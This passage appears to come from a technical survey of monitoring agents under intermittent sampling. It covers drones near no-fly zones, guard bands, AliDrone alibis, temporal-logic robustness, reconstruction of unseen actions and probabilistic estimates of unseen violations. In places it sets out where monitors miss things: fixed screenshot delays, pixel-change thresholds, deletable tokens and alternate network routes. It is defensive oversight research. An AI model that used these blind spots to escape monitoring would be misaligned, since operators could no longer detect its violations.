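Sampling at random times gives an unbiased estimate of the share of time an agent spends inside the region. If the agent spends 2% of its time inside, each sample has a 2% chance of catching it there, so on average 2% of samples will. A fixed schedule with a random starting point also gives an unbiased estimate.

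An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but it can be far off for a single day. Suppose a drone flies around the clock and makes one 6-second visit to a forbidden region in 24 hours, which is 0.007% of the day. A monitor that samples once a minute has a 90% chance of missing the visit and estimating zero. Otherwise, one of its 1,440 samples falls within the visit, and it estimates a full minute.

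The number of visits is harder to estimate. Psychologists who observe behaviour in classrooms have the same difficulty. Manolov and Losada (2017) studied it in *Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation* by simulating behaviour that starts and stops after random lengths of time. Sampling at fixed intervals correctly estimated, on average, the share of time the behaviour took up. But counting each sample that found the behaviour as one episode gave too few episodes when the interval was longer than the average episode, too many when it was shorter, and the right number on average when the two were equal.

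N visits with a mean length of m seconds last Nm seconds in total, so sampling every T seconds produces Nm/T inside samples on average. The monitor can therefore estimate the number of visits by multiplying the number of inside samples by T/m. For example, ten 6-second visits produce one inside sample on average at one sample a minute, and multiplying by 60/6 gives ten.

This correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. If the ten visits are detected independently, the monitor has a 35% chance of getting no samples inside the region and estimating zero visits. It has a 39% chance of estimating ten and a 19% chance of estimating twenty. An operator can use such estimates to compare months of activity, but they're of little use for judging one afternoon.

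When visits last much longer than T, the monitor can instead count each unbroken series of inside samples as one visit. According to a condition that Manolov and Losada cite, this count is unbiased if T is shorter than the shortest visit and less than half the shortest time between visits. If T is longer, the monitor can miss short visits and can merge two visits when the agent leaves and returns between samples.

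### Why the detected visits are longer than average

The correction T/m requires the mean length of all visits, but detected visits tend to be longer than average. Suppose an agent makes 60 visits over several days, half lasting 2 seconds and half lasting 10. A monitor that samples once a minute catches, on average, one short visit and five long ones. The mean length of all visits is 6 seconds, but the mean of the detected visits is 8.7. Using 8.7 in the correction gives an estimate of about 42 visits instead of 60. If visit lengths are exponentially distributed and the sampling interval is much longer than the visits, detected visits are on average about twice as long as visits overall, so using their mean gives about half the true count.

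If a fuller record, such as the drone's onboard log, later shows how long each detected visit lasted, the operator can correct the count without knowing the mean length of all visits. A detected visit of length d counts as T/d visits, or as one if it lasted longer than T. In the example, the short visit counts as 30 visits and each of the five long ones counts as 6, which gives the correct total of 60. The shortest visits have the largest weights, so a single chance detection can change the estimate greatly.

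Without a fuller record, the samples can still indicate that T is too long. *The relevance of a right scale for sampling* reports that the most common events in behaviour recorded once a second lasted a single interval, and infers that the behaviour may change on a scale shorter than a second. Likewise, if most of the visits a monitor detects appear in only one sample, it has probably missed many more.

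*A methodological approach to compare continuous and instantaneous sampling*, a study of dairy cows after calving, reports that estimates of standing time agreed closely with continuous recording at every interval from 30 seconds to ten minutes. Sampling was less reliable for rare behaviours. Nursing appeared only once, and observations every 30 seconds caught it, but those at longer intervals did not. Restlessness appeared only in the continuous record. A sampling interval that works well for describing an agent's usual activity may therefore be far too long for finding a brief violation.

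### Reading a share of whole runs

An operator with too many logs to read may select some complete runs at random instead of sampling moments within every run. Paxson calls this kind of selection, in which each event has the same fixed chance p, *geometric sampling*. If k runs contain a violation, the chance of selecting at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each run is sampled independently with probability p = 5% and 20 runs contain violations, the chance of sampling at least one of those 20 is 64%. With only one violating run, the chance is 5%. There must be 59 violating runs for the chance to reach 95%.

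The formula holds only if the reader recognises the violation in every violating run they read. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, p becomes 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 violating runs falls to 56%.

The calculation also assumes that each run is selected at random, independently of the others. The violating runs can be related. Even if all 20 came from one user with a faulty configuration, the operator would have a 64% chance of selecting at least one. But if the operator selects 5% of users at random and reads all their runs, the operator will see either all 20 violating runs or none, and the chance of seeing them is only 5%.

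Reading 5% of runs in full can be less likely to catch a violation than observing every run 5% of the time. Suppose each of the 20 violating runs contains ten brief visits, and a monitor that samples all runs has an independent 5% chance of catching each visit. It has over a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the 200 visits, compared with 64% for reading 5% of runs in full. The advantage disappears if each violating run contains only one brief visit. Complete runs show the order of events, which the operator needs for rules that depend on earlier steps.

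### Evidence from agents that see screenshots

Computer-use agents operate programs through the screen, and they usually sample it themselves. Li and Shi measured how this affects them with DynaCU-Bench, 100 browser tasks that depend on changing images or sound. An agent that gets no sound and only one screenshot every few seconds misses speech, parts of videos, and notifications that disappear between screenshots. In one task, the agent has to count how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but the page rotates through the reviews and no screenshot shows all of them. Many older benchmarks don't test this. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes those benchmarks' tasks as fully observable at each step and introduces tasks in which important states occur between observations.

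Li and Shi's Agent-Computer Observation Interface captures the screen about three times a second between the agent's steps. It skips a capture if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept, and it passes up to five images to the agent at each step. It also transcribes speech and has the agent's model write descriptions of anything new, which stay available after the images are gone. With this interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82 of the 100 tasks, up from 38, and 9 of the ten tasks with brief notifications, up from 4. The other models they tested gained between 9 and 48 percentage points overall.

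More frequent observation accounts for only part of this improvement. The interface also gives the model a list of the elements on the page and a structured history of its earlier steps, and these alone raised Claude's score from 38 to 57. Adding the extra images brought it to 58. The images helped more once the model had sound and written descriptions, raising the score from 72 to 82. Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task, and two repeats of the full setup scored 78 and 76.

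A later test in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from the interface. The test removed the list of page elements and ran two different models on the 49 tasks that need no sound. With the larger model, agents succeeded 37.4% of the time with the interface and 39.5% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On the notification tasks, both rates were 36.7%. The interface passed on only 0.33 extra images per step in those tasks because its rule for detecting changes rarely triggered.

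Watching more closely did not solve the notification tasks either. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, which captures the screen ten times a second and interrupts the agent's reasoning when something important changes. It raised the larger model's overall success rate to 44.2%, but the model completed 33.3% of the notification tasks. On the tasks that agents failed in every attempt, with or without NightWatch, the model took 9.1 seconds to generate each step, and the information it needed often changed before it could respond.

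Both studies measure how well an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them, not how often a monitor catches violations. A monitor that only detects violations can save images and examine them later, because it doesn't have to click on a notification before it disappears. But the same limits on capturing events apply. With an image every third of a second, a monitor captures everything that stays on the screen longer than that, but only about 30% of events that last a tenth of a second.

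The monitor must also keep what it captures. On a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels, the 1% rule discards any change of fewer than 9,216 pixels. A new host name in the browser's address bar could easily change fewer pixels than that, and the record would then omit it even though the monitor had captured it.

A monitor that reads only the agent's own screenshots has the same gaps as the agent, and the timing of those gaps is tied to the agent's actions rather than random. In Li and Shi's setup, the agent waits two seconds after each action before taking the next screenshot. If a click triggers a warning that appears at once and lasts 1.5 seconds, the screenshot always comes too late to catch it, although the formula d/T gives a 38% chance of catching it when screenshots are four seconds apart. Su and colleagues report that the waiting time in the official scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop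 tasks, ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. Whether the record shows such a warning can therefore depend on which script the operator used.

A monitor that approves actions in advance may also judge them from an outdated screenshot, because the screen can change before the agent acts. In Su and colleagues' tests of ordinary agents on OSWorld, the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. Most of these changes were elsewhere on the screen, and the area around the target changed for only 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular spot. On the more dynamic pages of DynaCU-Bench, the area around the target changed for 15.9% of such actions when NightWatch ran without its final check before each action.

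## Ruling out an entry between two samples

Two consecutive samples outside the forbidden region do not show where the agent was between them. But if the agent's top speed is known, the monitor can calculate whether the agent had time to reach the region and then get to its position in the second sample. If it did not, the monitor can rule out an entry between the samples.

### The ellipse test

Suppose a drone reports from point A and then, T seconds later, from point B, and its speed never exceeds v. If it passed through a point p in between, it flew at least the straight-line distance |A − p| to get there and at least |p − B| to continue to B. It can't have flown more than vT in total, so

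|A − p| + |p − B| ≤ vT.

The points that satisfy this inequality form an ellipse with the two samples as its foci, or an ellipsoid if altitude matters. If the ellipse does not touch the forbidden region, the drone can't have entered the region during the gap.

The ellipse is widest when A and B are the same point. It is then a circle of radius vT/2, because the drone could have flown that far in any direction and returned. If A and B are exactly vT apart, the ellipse shrinks to the straight line between them. If they are further apart, the drone could not have flown between them in time, so at least one of the positions, the timestamps or the assumed top speed must be wrong.

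The test also corrects the earlier false alarm at the square corner, where the monitor joined two reports with a straight line through the zone. In the ten seconds between those reports, the drone could have flown 150 metres. It could therefore have cut through the zone or taken the 140-metre route around the corner, so the correct verdict is "unknown". If the reports had been nine seconds apart, the drone could have flown only 135 metres. Unless it could fly over the zone, every possible path would then cross it, and the verdict would be "violated" even though neither report came from inside.

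### Distances and the guard band

A simpler test needs only a, the distance from A to the nearest point of the region, and b, the distance from B to its nearest point. Every point p in the region satisfies |A − p| ≥ a and |p − B| ≥ b. If

a + b > vT,

no point of the region can lie in the ellipse, and an entry is impossible.

For example, if a drone is sampled 30 metres from the edge of a forbidden region and then 40 metres from it, the drone must have flown at least 70 metres to enter the region between the samples. Its top speed is 20 metres per second. If the samples are two seconds apart, it could have flown at most 40 metres, so the test rules out an entry. If they are five seconds apart, it could have flown 100 metres, so the test can't rule one out.

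The same numbers give the longest time an unseen visit could have lasted. The drone needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach the zone from 30 metres away, and at least two seconds to get from the zone to a point 40 metres away. In a five-second gap, this leaves at most 1.5 seconds inside. The drone can fly at most 30 metres in that time, so it can have gone no more than 15 metres into the zone and out again. An operator can use these limits to decide whether the gap is worth investigating.

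The simpler test sometimes fails to rule out an entry that the full ellipse test can rule out, especially if the drone flies alongside the zone. Suppose two samples are taken four seconds apart, at points 60 metres apart along a long straight edge of the zone and each 30 metres from it. At 20 metres per second, the drone could have flown 80 metres. Since a + b is only 60 metres, the simpler test can't rule out an entry. But the shortest route between the two points that touches the edge is about 85 metres, so the ellipse doesn't reach the zone. A monitor can therefore run the simpler test on every gap and compute the ellipse only where that test doesn't rule out an entry.

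If samples arrive at a fixed interval, the designer can turn the test into a guard band. When every sample is more than vT/2 from the region, a + b always exceeds vT, and the drone can't have entered in any gap. For a drone that flies at up to 15 metres per second and reports every ten seconds, the guard band is 75 metres wide. If each reported position can be wrong by up to e metres, the true distance may be e metres shorter than the measured one, so the guard band becomes

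vT/2 + e.

An error of five metres therefore widens it to 80 metres. If the drone reports a grid cell instead of a point, the monitor should measure from the part of the cell closest to the region.

The values of v and T must match the actual flight. If one report is lost, the gap lasts 20 seconds, and the samples on either side must average more than 150 metres from the zone instead of 75. v must be the drone's speed over the ground, including the effect of any tailwind.

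This guard band can rule out an entry only after the second sample arrives. A drone that reports from 80 metres outside the zone can be 70 metres inside when it next reports. To prevent an entry using only the latest sample, the alarm line has to be at least vT plus the distance the drone covers while it receives an order and stops away from the zone. A wider band produces more false alarms.

### Proving that a drone stayed out

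*AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) uses the ellipse test to let a drone's operator prove that the drone stayed out of private airspace. Zone owners register circular no-fly zones with an auditor, such as a local agent of the aviation regulator. Before a flight, the operator asks the auditor for the zones in the area. The drone records its positions as it flies, and the operator submits the record afterwards. If a zone owner reports seeing the drone nearby, the auditor checks the record.

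The record is a *sufficient alibi* if, for every pair of successive samples, the ellipse misses every zone. Liu and colleagues use a top speed of 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second), the legal limit for drones in the United States. If the alibi is insufficient, the auditor concludes that the drone violated the zone, even though the record does not establish that it entered. This places the burden of proof on the operator.

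An operator who took a forbidden shortcut might submit an invented route, an old one or one from another drone. To prevent this, the drone reads and signs its GPS positions inside a protected part of its processor, with a key the operator cannot access. The auditor can then detect any change to the record. The signatures do not protect against false radio signals that mislead the GPS receiver. In the prototype, an operator could also replace the receiver with a device that generates false positions, so Liu and colleagues recommend building the receiver into the hardware.

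Signing takes much more computation than reading a position, so the drone reads its GPS at the full rate of R times a second but signs only the readings it needs. Let D<sub>1</sub> be its distance from the nearest zone at the last signed sample, D<sub>2</sub> its distance now, and t the time since that sample. The current reading completes a sufficient alibi as long as D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub> − vt is not negative. By the next reading, t will have grown by 1/R and the drone may have flown v/R closer to the zone, so this quantity can fall by up to 2v/R. The drone therefore signs the current reading when

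0 ≤ D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub> − vt < 2v/R.

At five readings a second, it signs when fewer than 18 metres are left. A drone hovering a kilometre from a zone would sign a reading about every 44 seconds, and one hovering 20 metres away would sign every 0.6 seconds.

The researchers tested this with a car instead of a drone. In one test, they started about nine metres outside an airport's eight-kilometre no-fly zone and drove away for 12 minutes. Adaptive sampling needed 14 signed samples, while sampling once a second produced 649. In another, they drove about 1.6 kilometres through a residential area and treated each of 94 houses as a no-fly zone with a six-metre radius. Sampling twice a second left 39 gaps in which an entry could not be ruled out, and sampling three times a second left 9. Adaptive sampling did as well as signing five readings a second.

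Five readings a second still left one gap in which the readings could not rule out an entry. It occurred 7.6 metres from a zone, when the GPS receiver skipped an update. At that rate the guard band, vT/2, is normally 4.5 metres, and the car never came closer to a zone than 6.4 metres. The missed update doubled the interval and widened the guard band to 8.9 metres. These counts use the a + b test, so the full ellipse test might have cleared some of the gaps.

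On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small four-core computer, signing five readings a second with a 1024-bit key used 5.6% of total processing capacity. Adaptive sampling reduced this to 1.6% on the residential route and 0.02% on the airport route. The program used 3.3 megabytes of memory, or 0.3%. The researchers estimated from processor use that even five signatures a second added only about 0.01 watts to the power draw. With a more secure 2048-bit key, signing three readings a second took 16.8% of capacity, and the system could not keep up with five. Liu and colleagues suggest storing a flight's readings in protected memory and signing them all at once.

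The choice of top speed matters more to the proof than this overhead. An operator willing to break the no-fly rule may also break the legal speed limit, so a drone that can fly faster than 100 miles per hour could enter a zone and still present a sufficient alibi. Liu and colleagues describe a typical drone as flying at up to 40 miles per hour, and for such a drone the legal limit makes the ellipses larger than necessary. A limit based on the drone's hardware would be safer and more precise, if the auditor could verify it.

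The method can also protect the operator's privacy, because ruling out an entry between two samples requires only those two samples. Liu and colleagues propose encrypting each sample with its own key. If someone accuses the operator of entering a zone at a particular time, the operator reveals the keys for the samples just before and after that time and keeps the rest of the route secret.

### Margins for rules about time

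Many rules require more than staying out of one place. An operator may require a drone to reach its landing pad within a minute of a low-battery warning, or to hover after a stop order. *Temporal logic* is a family of formal languages for such rules, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". When a rule written in temporal logic is applied to measurements such as distance, it can evaluate to a number instead of only true or false.

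This number, the *robustness*, measures how far the behaviour is from switching between satisfying and violating the rule. For the rule "the drone is always outside the zone", it is the smallest signed distance from the zone during the flight. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values. If a rule says a condition "eventually" holds, its robustness is the condition's largest value over the period. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives the standard result that positive robustness means the behaviour satisfies the rule and negative robustness means it violates it.

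A large enough robustness at the samples can rule out a violation between them. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the measured quantities change at most in proportion to the state, then so does the robustness of the whole rule. Two behaviours that never differ by much therefore have similar robustness. For a drone, moving one metre changes the distance from the zone by at most one metre. The drone is always within T/2 seconds of a sample, so its distance from the zone is at most vT/2 less than at that sample. If the smallest sampled distance exceeds vT/2, which is the same condition as the guard band, the drone stays outside the zone for the whole flight.

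*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) applies the idea to rules with time limits. If the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the samples satisfy the rule robustly, the continuous signal satisfies it too. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that the earlier paper's error bound requires samples dense enough for the rule. For example, a monitor that samples once a minute can't check whether a drone responds within ten seconds, even if the drone stays far from every zone.

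Robustness can also be too cautious, because it may be zero even when the behaviour clearly satisfies the rule. For example, the rule "the drone is at least 100 metres from the zone or less than 100 metres from it" is always true, but its robustness is zero when the drone is exactly 100 metres away. A monitor that relies on robustness would then return "unknown".

A monitor can use periods when a condition is known to hold, instead of a margin in metres. A sample taken *a* metres from a zone shows that the drone was outside for at least *a*/*v* seconds before and after it. *MITL Verification Under Timing Uncertainty* (Selvaratnam, Cantoni and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that combines such periods for simple conditions into corresponding periods for a complex rule. The algorithm does not require frequent sampling, but long gaps between the known periods will leave the result uncertain.

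Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, use true-or-false conditions instead of distances. They assume that each combination of these conditions lasts at least one sampling interval. Under this assumption, they prove that a rule can carry over from samples to continuous time if its time limits are adjusted and it does not nest one temporal operator inside another.

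Suppose the monitor samples every second, and all its samples satisfy the rule "whenever the stop signal is on, the drone hovers throughout the period from two to five seconds later". In continuous time, this guarantees hovering only from three to four seconds later, because the signal and the hovering may each have started or stopped between samples. A period throughout which something must hold shrinks by one sampling interval at each end, and a period within which something must happen grows by one at each end. If the drone in the samples always lands at some point from two to five seconds after an order, the guarantee in continuous time is only that it lands from one to six seconds after.

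A drone that clips the corner of a zone violates Furia and Rossi's assumption, because its visit can be arbitrarily short. A guard band of width vT/2 around the zone handles these short visits. To touch the zone, the drone has to cross the band on the way in and again on the way out, which takes at least T seconds in total. The drone therefore spends at least one sampling interval beyond the alarm line, and the monitor will take a sample during that time.

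### Keeping a controlled system safe between updates

Sampling creates a similar problem for a controller that steers the system. A *control barrier function* is a function of the state that measures how close the system is to the edge of the safe set. For a drone, it could be based on the distance d from a no-fly zone. The controller limits the drone's approach speed to α(d), which shrinks to zero as d does, so a drone that always obeys the limit never enters the zone.

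In practice, a controller measures the state every T seconds and keeps its command constant in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that obeying the limit only at the moments of measurement does not guarantee safety. A command that was safe at the last measurement may carry the system over the edge before the next. They therefore subtract a margin ν, which depends on T:

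approach speed at the sample ≤ α(d) − ν.

The margin can keep the system out of a strip just inside the edge of the safe set. Breeden and colleagues call the strip's width the *physical margin*. It has the same purpose as a guard band, and its size depends on how the designer bounds movement between samples. If the bound uses only the maximum speed, the width is proportional to the sampling interval T. Breeden and colleagues' best method also uses the measured rate of approach and bounds how much that rate can change before the next sample. The width is then proportional to T², so halving T reduces it to a quarter.

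In a simulation of a simple vehicle driving around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units, an earlier method required a physical margin of about 10<sup>42</sup> units at a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds. The guarantee was valid, but a margin that large would keep the vehicle from going anywhere near the obstacle. A tighter bound based on speed reduced the margin to 0.54 units, and the new method reduced it to 0.013. Only controllers using the new method could drive through a corridor 0.3 units wide, while the others stopped.

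A monitor can use the same idea if the drone reports its velocity as well as its position. The monitor extends each report forwards and backwards in a straight line at the reported velocity. If the drone's acceleration never exceeds c, it is at most ct²/2 from that line t seconds before or after the report. Every moment in a gap is within T/2 of a report, so the deviation is at most cT²/8. With c = 5 metres per second squared and reports every two seconds, this bound is 2.5 metres. The bound from position alone, vT/2, is 15 metres for a drone with a top speed v of 15 metres per second. With reports every ten seconds, the bounds are 62.5 and 75 metres, so knowing the velocity helps little when the gaps are long.

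Unlike the controller, the monitor can only infer where the drone went. Breeden and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the system follows the controller's commands and that the model of its movement is correct.

### Reconstructing unseen actions

Robustness, which Fainekos and Pappas define in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, requires a measure of distance between states. Rooms, files and hosts often have no useful distance between them, but there may still be limits on how an agent can get from one to another. A monitor can list the actions consistent with what it observed and check whether they all break the rule.

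*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) illustrates this with three robots that move between six offices. A robot may not enter an office that another robot occupied when the move began. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, the robots are in offices a, d and e. The monitor sees the first robot move from a to b but not what the other two do.

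At the next step, a camera shows the third robot leaving office a. It must therefore have moved from e to a in the step before, when the first robot still occupied a. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation, because the monitor can determine which forbidden action took place. The corridors from d lead only to a and e, so the second robot must have gone to one of them. Both were occupied, so it broke the rule either way. Criado and Such call this a *discovered* violation, because the monitor can determine that the robot broke the rule but not which forbidden move it made. If one of the two offices had been empty, the verdict would have been unknown.

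The monitor can work from partial information about the building before and after each step. It adds the observed actions to this information and removes every unobserved action that contradicts it. A full search considers all combinations of the robots' actions and keeps the actions that appear in every possible solution. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Criado and Such also propose an approximate method that considers each robot separately and can handle hundreds of robots.

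The approximate method was tested in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The table gives the share of violations detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | Identified with reconstruction | Discovered as well | Total with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
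| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% | 95% |

Reconstruction roughly doubled detection when cameras covered a fifth of the corridors, but it detected nothing when there were no cameras. The gain was also larger when the robots had fewer choices about where to move. In a separate test with randomly chosen camera coverage, reconstruction raised detection from 51% to 98% in buildings with only as many corridors as offices. When every office had a corridor to every other, it raised detection only from 42% to 56%.

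These results assume that the monitor knows every possible action and that only the robots change the state. If there is an undocumented door, a violation labelled "certain" may not have happened. The robots also did not try to avoid the cameras, so the percentages are weak evidence about an agent that does.

### Carrying a gap through a calculation

Some monitors calculate values from a stream of events, such as the number of failed logins since the last successful one. Leucker and colleagues extend TeSSLa, a language for describing such calculations. At each moment, an ordinary TeSSLa stream has either an event with a known value or no event. In an *abstract event stream*, a moment can also have an event with an unknown value or fall in a gap, where any events may have occurred. One abstract stream therefore represents every complete stream that fits the record.

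The extended language replaces each operation with a version that works on abstract streams. In one of Leucker and colleagues' examples, a monitor keeps a running sum of numbers and sets it to zero at each reset. During a gap in the numbers, the sum is unknown. When the number 3 arrives after the gap, the monitor can detect that the sum has changed but cannot compute its value. After the next reset, the sum is exact again.

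A monitor for a software agent could track in the same way whether the agent has permission to contact a partner's server. If the log has a gap, someone may have withdrawn the permission without the monitor recording it. The next recorded approval shows that later contacts are permitted, but not whether the agent contacted the server during the gap. The monitor should therefore keep the verdict for that period as unknown, even once it can give definite verdicts again.

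Leucker and colleagues prove that any definite result holds for every complete stream that fits the record, but the results can be less definite than necessary. Suppose a monitor must compute the time of the last event before a certain moment, and the record has a gap between the last recorded event and that moment. The correct answer is a range from the time of the last recorded event to the end of the gap. But combining two of the basic operations gives only "unknown", because one of them discards the fact that the value is a time. They added a special operation that returns the correct range.

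In tests, the method was as precise as possible for simple counts, sums and filters but lost precision in some more complex calculations. It typically increases computation by a constant factor, so it remains practical for long logs. It requires the start and end times of each gap. If a log silently drops entries, the monitor will treat the missing period as one in which nothing happened. Because the method allows for any events in a gap, a designer who wants to use a speed limit or a map of corridors has to add it to the calculation.

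### When the method works for software agents

For a software agent, the monitor can use time instead of distance. Let a be the shortest time the agent needs to get from the state in the first snapshot to the forbidden region, and b the shortest time it needs to get from that region to the state in the second snapshot. An entry is impossible if a + b is longer than the time between the snapshots.

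On an open network, both times are close to zero. An agent can connect to a forbidden host, send a file and disconnect in a fraction of a second, and the list of open connections looks the same before and after. The monitor therefore learns almost nothing about the time between two clean snapshots taken ten seconds apart. The verdict is unknown, and more frequent snapshots change it only if the interval becomes shorter than the briefest possible connection.

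A chain of required permissions can make a and b much longer. Suppose the payroll server accepts only connections with a token, which the access system issues ten minutes after the agent requests it. The token then stays on the system's list for an hour, and the agent can't remove it. If two snapshots of the list show neither a request nor a token, an agent that entered between the snapshots must have waited at least ten minutes for a token and then an hour for it to leave the list. Snapshots less than 70 minutes apart therefore rule out an entry. If the agent could delete its token, the limit would fall to ten minutes.

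The waiting time matters more than the number of steps, because an agent can collect four permissions in seconds if software grants each one automatically. The argument also fails if the agent has another way in, such as a stolen token, a second account or a server that contacts payroll on its behalf. A software designer has to find and close each of these routes, whereas physics rules out most shortcuts for a drone.

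A rate limit can rule out an unseen connection even without a chain of permissions. Suppose a network proxy allows the agent one new connection every 30 seconds, but the log sometimes loses entries. If the log shows permitted connections at noon and 50 seconds later, the agent can't have made another in between, because the two would then have to be at least 60 seconds apart. If they are 60 seconds or more apart, the agent could have made an unlogged connection between them, and a single connection is enough to reach a forbidden host. The limit must apply to connections, not tool calls, since one call can open many connections.

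The designer can also have the proxy count connections on a counter that the agent can't reset. If the count rises by three between two snapshots and the log contains three permitted connections from that period, the log is complete. If the count rises by four, the agent made a connection that the log doesn't show, though the count doesn't reveal where it went. A trustworthy record of the distance a drone has flown could also help rule out an entry. In the earlier example with samples five seconds apart, the drone had to fly at least 70 metres to enter the zone and return. The speed limit alone allowed that, but a record showing that the drone had flown only 45 metres between the samples would rule it out.

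## Estimating the chance of an unseen entry

When neither a speed limit nor a map of possible moves rules out an entry during a gap, the verdict is unknown. An operator with hundreds of such gaps still has to decide which to investigate first. To do that, they need a model of the agent's behaviour that estimates how likely each possible path is.

### Random motion near a straight edge

The simplest model is Brownian motion, in which the agent's movement at each moment is random and independent of its earlier movement. A drone hovering in gusty wind behaves roughly like this. If s is the standard deviation of the agent's movement towards or away from the zone in one second, the standard deviation over t seconds is s√t, because random movements partly cancel out.

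Suppose two samples T seconds apart place the drone a and b metres outside a zone with a straight edge. The chance that it crossed the edge in between is

exp(−2ab/(s²T)).

The formula follows from a mirror argument. For any path that touches the edge and ends b metres outside, reflecting everything after the first touch across the edge gives an equally likely path that ends b metres inside. Every path that ends inside must touch the edge, so the two groups of paths match one to one. The chance of a crossing is therefore the likelihood of moving a + b metres in T seconds divided by the likelihood of moving |a − b| metres. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s√T, this ratio simplifies to the formula above.

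If both samples are 10 metres from the edge, s is 5 and the samples are four seconds apart, the chance of a crossing is exp(−2), or 13.5%. Doubling the interval raises it to 37%. Doubling both distances instead lowers it to 0.03%. The risk also grows over a flight. If the drone is 10 metres from the edge at every sample across ten four-second gaps, the chance of at least one crossing is 77%.

A steady wind does not change the result, because the two samples already reflect how far it carried the drone. If the zone is a square, the operator can apply the formula to the straight line along its nearest side. The drone can't enter the square without crossing that line, so the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of entry under the model.

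The model is a much worse fit for a drone on a planned route. Suppose a drone flies towards or away from the zone at a steady 5 metres per second for long periods. Samples one second apart give s = 5, but samples four seconds apart show movements of 20 metres, so s = 20/√4 = 10. With s = 10, the chance in the example is 61% instead of 13.5%. An operator can check for this by estimating s from samples at several different spacings. If the estimates differ widely, the drone's movement is not Brownian. The formula also never gives a chance of zero, so the operator should first apply the speed-limit test, which can rule out a crossing.

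### How often the samples show a crossing

The same model shows how much a monitor undercounts crossings when it relies only on samples. Broadie, Glasserman and Kou (1997) studied this for financial options that depend on whether a price ever touches a barrier. They showed that checking at intervals of T has almost the same effect as watching continuously but moving the barrier further from the starting point by

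0.5826 s√T.

The shift is the path's average distance past the barrier at the first sample on the other side. With s = 5 and T = 4, the shift is 5.8 metres.

For example, a drone that starts 30 metres from a zone and drifts randomly for 100 seconds has a 55% chance of touching the zone's edge. A monitor that samples every four seconds has a 47% chance of detecting an entry, about the same as a continuous monitor would have if the edge were 35.8 metres away. About one in seven flights that enter the zone therefore has no sample inside it.

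Moving the alarm line 5.8 metres outwards would make the share of flights that trigger an alarm equal the share that enter the region. Only the totals would match, because some alarms would come from flights that stayed out and some entries would still go unseen. The 5.8-metre shift is much smaller than the guard band of vT/2, which is 30 metres for a drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second, because the guard band has to cover every possible path.

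### Agents that move between a few states

A software agent has no distance from a forbidden host, but an operator can group its states by how close they are to an entry. Suppose the agent is "far" when it has no access to the payroll network, "near" when it is logged in to that network, and "forbidden" when it is connected to the payroll server. In a *Markov chain*, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Complete logs might give these probabilities for one step:

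| From | To far | To near | To forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Near | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The monitor observes the agent near the forbidden state twice, four steps apart, with no observations in between. To find the chance that the agent entered the forbidden state during the gap, the monitor computes the probability that the agent is near that state at the end, first over all paths and then over only the paths that never enter it.

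| Steps after the first sample | Far, never entered | Near, never entered | Near, by any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.583 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.470 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.466 | 0.394 | 0.463 |

Each "never entered" value is calculated from the row above. For example, 0.583 is 0.200 × 0.10 + 0.750 × 0.75. After four steps, paths without an entry account for 0.394 of the 0.463, or 85.1%. The chance that the agent entered in between is therefore 14.9%.

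A monitor can predict an entry from the first sample alone, but once it has a later sample, it should use both to infer whether an entry occurred. Given only the first sample, the chance of an entry within the next four steps is 14.0%. The later sample changes this to 14.9% if the agent is near the forbidden region, or 3.0% if it is far away.

### When the log does not show the state

A log often contains only indirect evidence of the agent's state. A *hidden Markov model* represents this situation as a Markov chain whose states the observer can't see, but where each state produces observable events with certain probabilities. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses such a model to estimate the chance that a program broke a rule while its monitor was off.

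One of their examples tracks a command sent to an instrument on a Mars rover. The rule requires a success after every command, with no failure in between. The model has three hidden states. The first produces the event "command" and the second "dispatch". The third produces "success" with probability 0.97 and "failure" with probability 0.03. After a dispatch, the system reaches the third state with probability 0.93.

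The operator first learns the model's probabilities from complete logs and writes the rule as an automaton, like those that check tool calls. For "never enter the forbidden region", the automaton needs only the states "not entered" and "entered", and it never leaves the second. The monitor then tracks α(i, m), the joint probability of the events so far, hidden state i and automaton state m. When an event e arrives, it computes

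α<sub>new</sub>(j, n) = b<sub>j</sub>(e) × Σ α(i, m) A<sub>ij</sub>.

A<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of moving from hidden state i to j, and b<sub>j</sub>(e) is the probability that state j produces e. The sum covers every i and every m from which e moves the automaton to n. This extends the *forward algorithm*, the standard method for such models.

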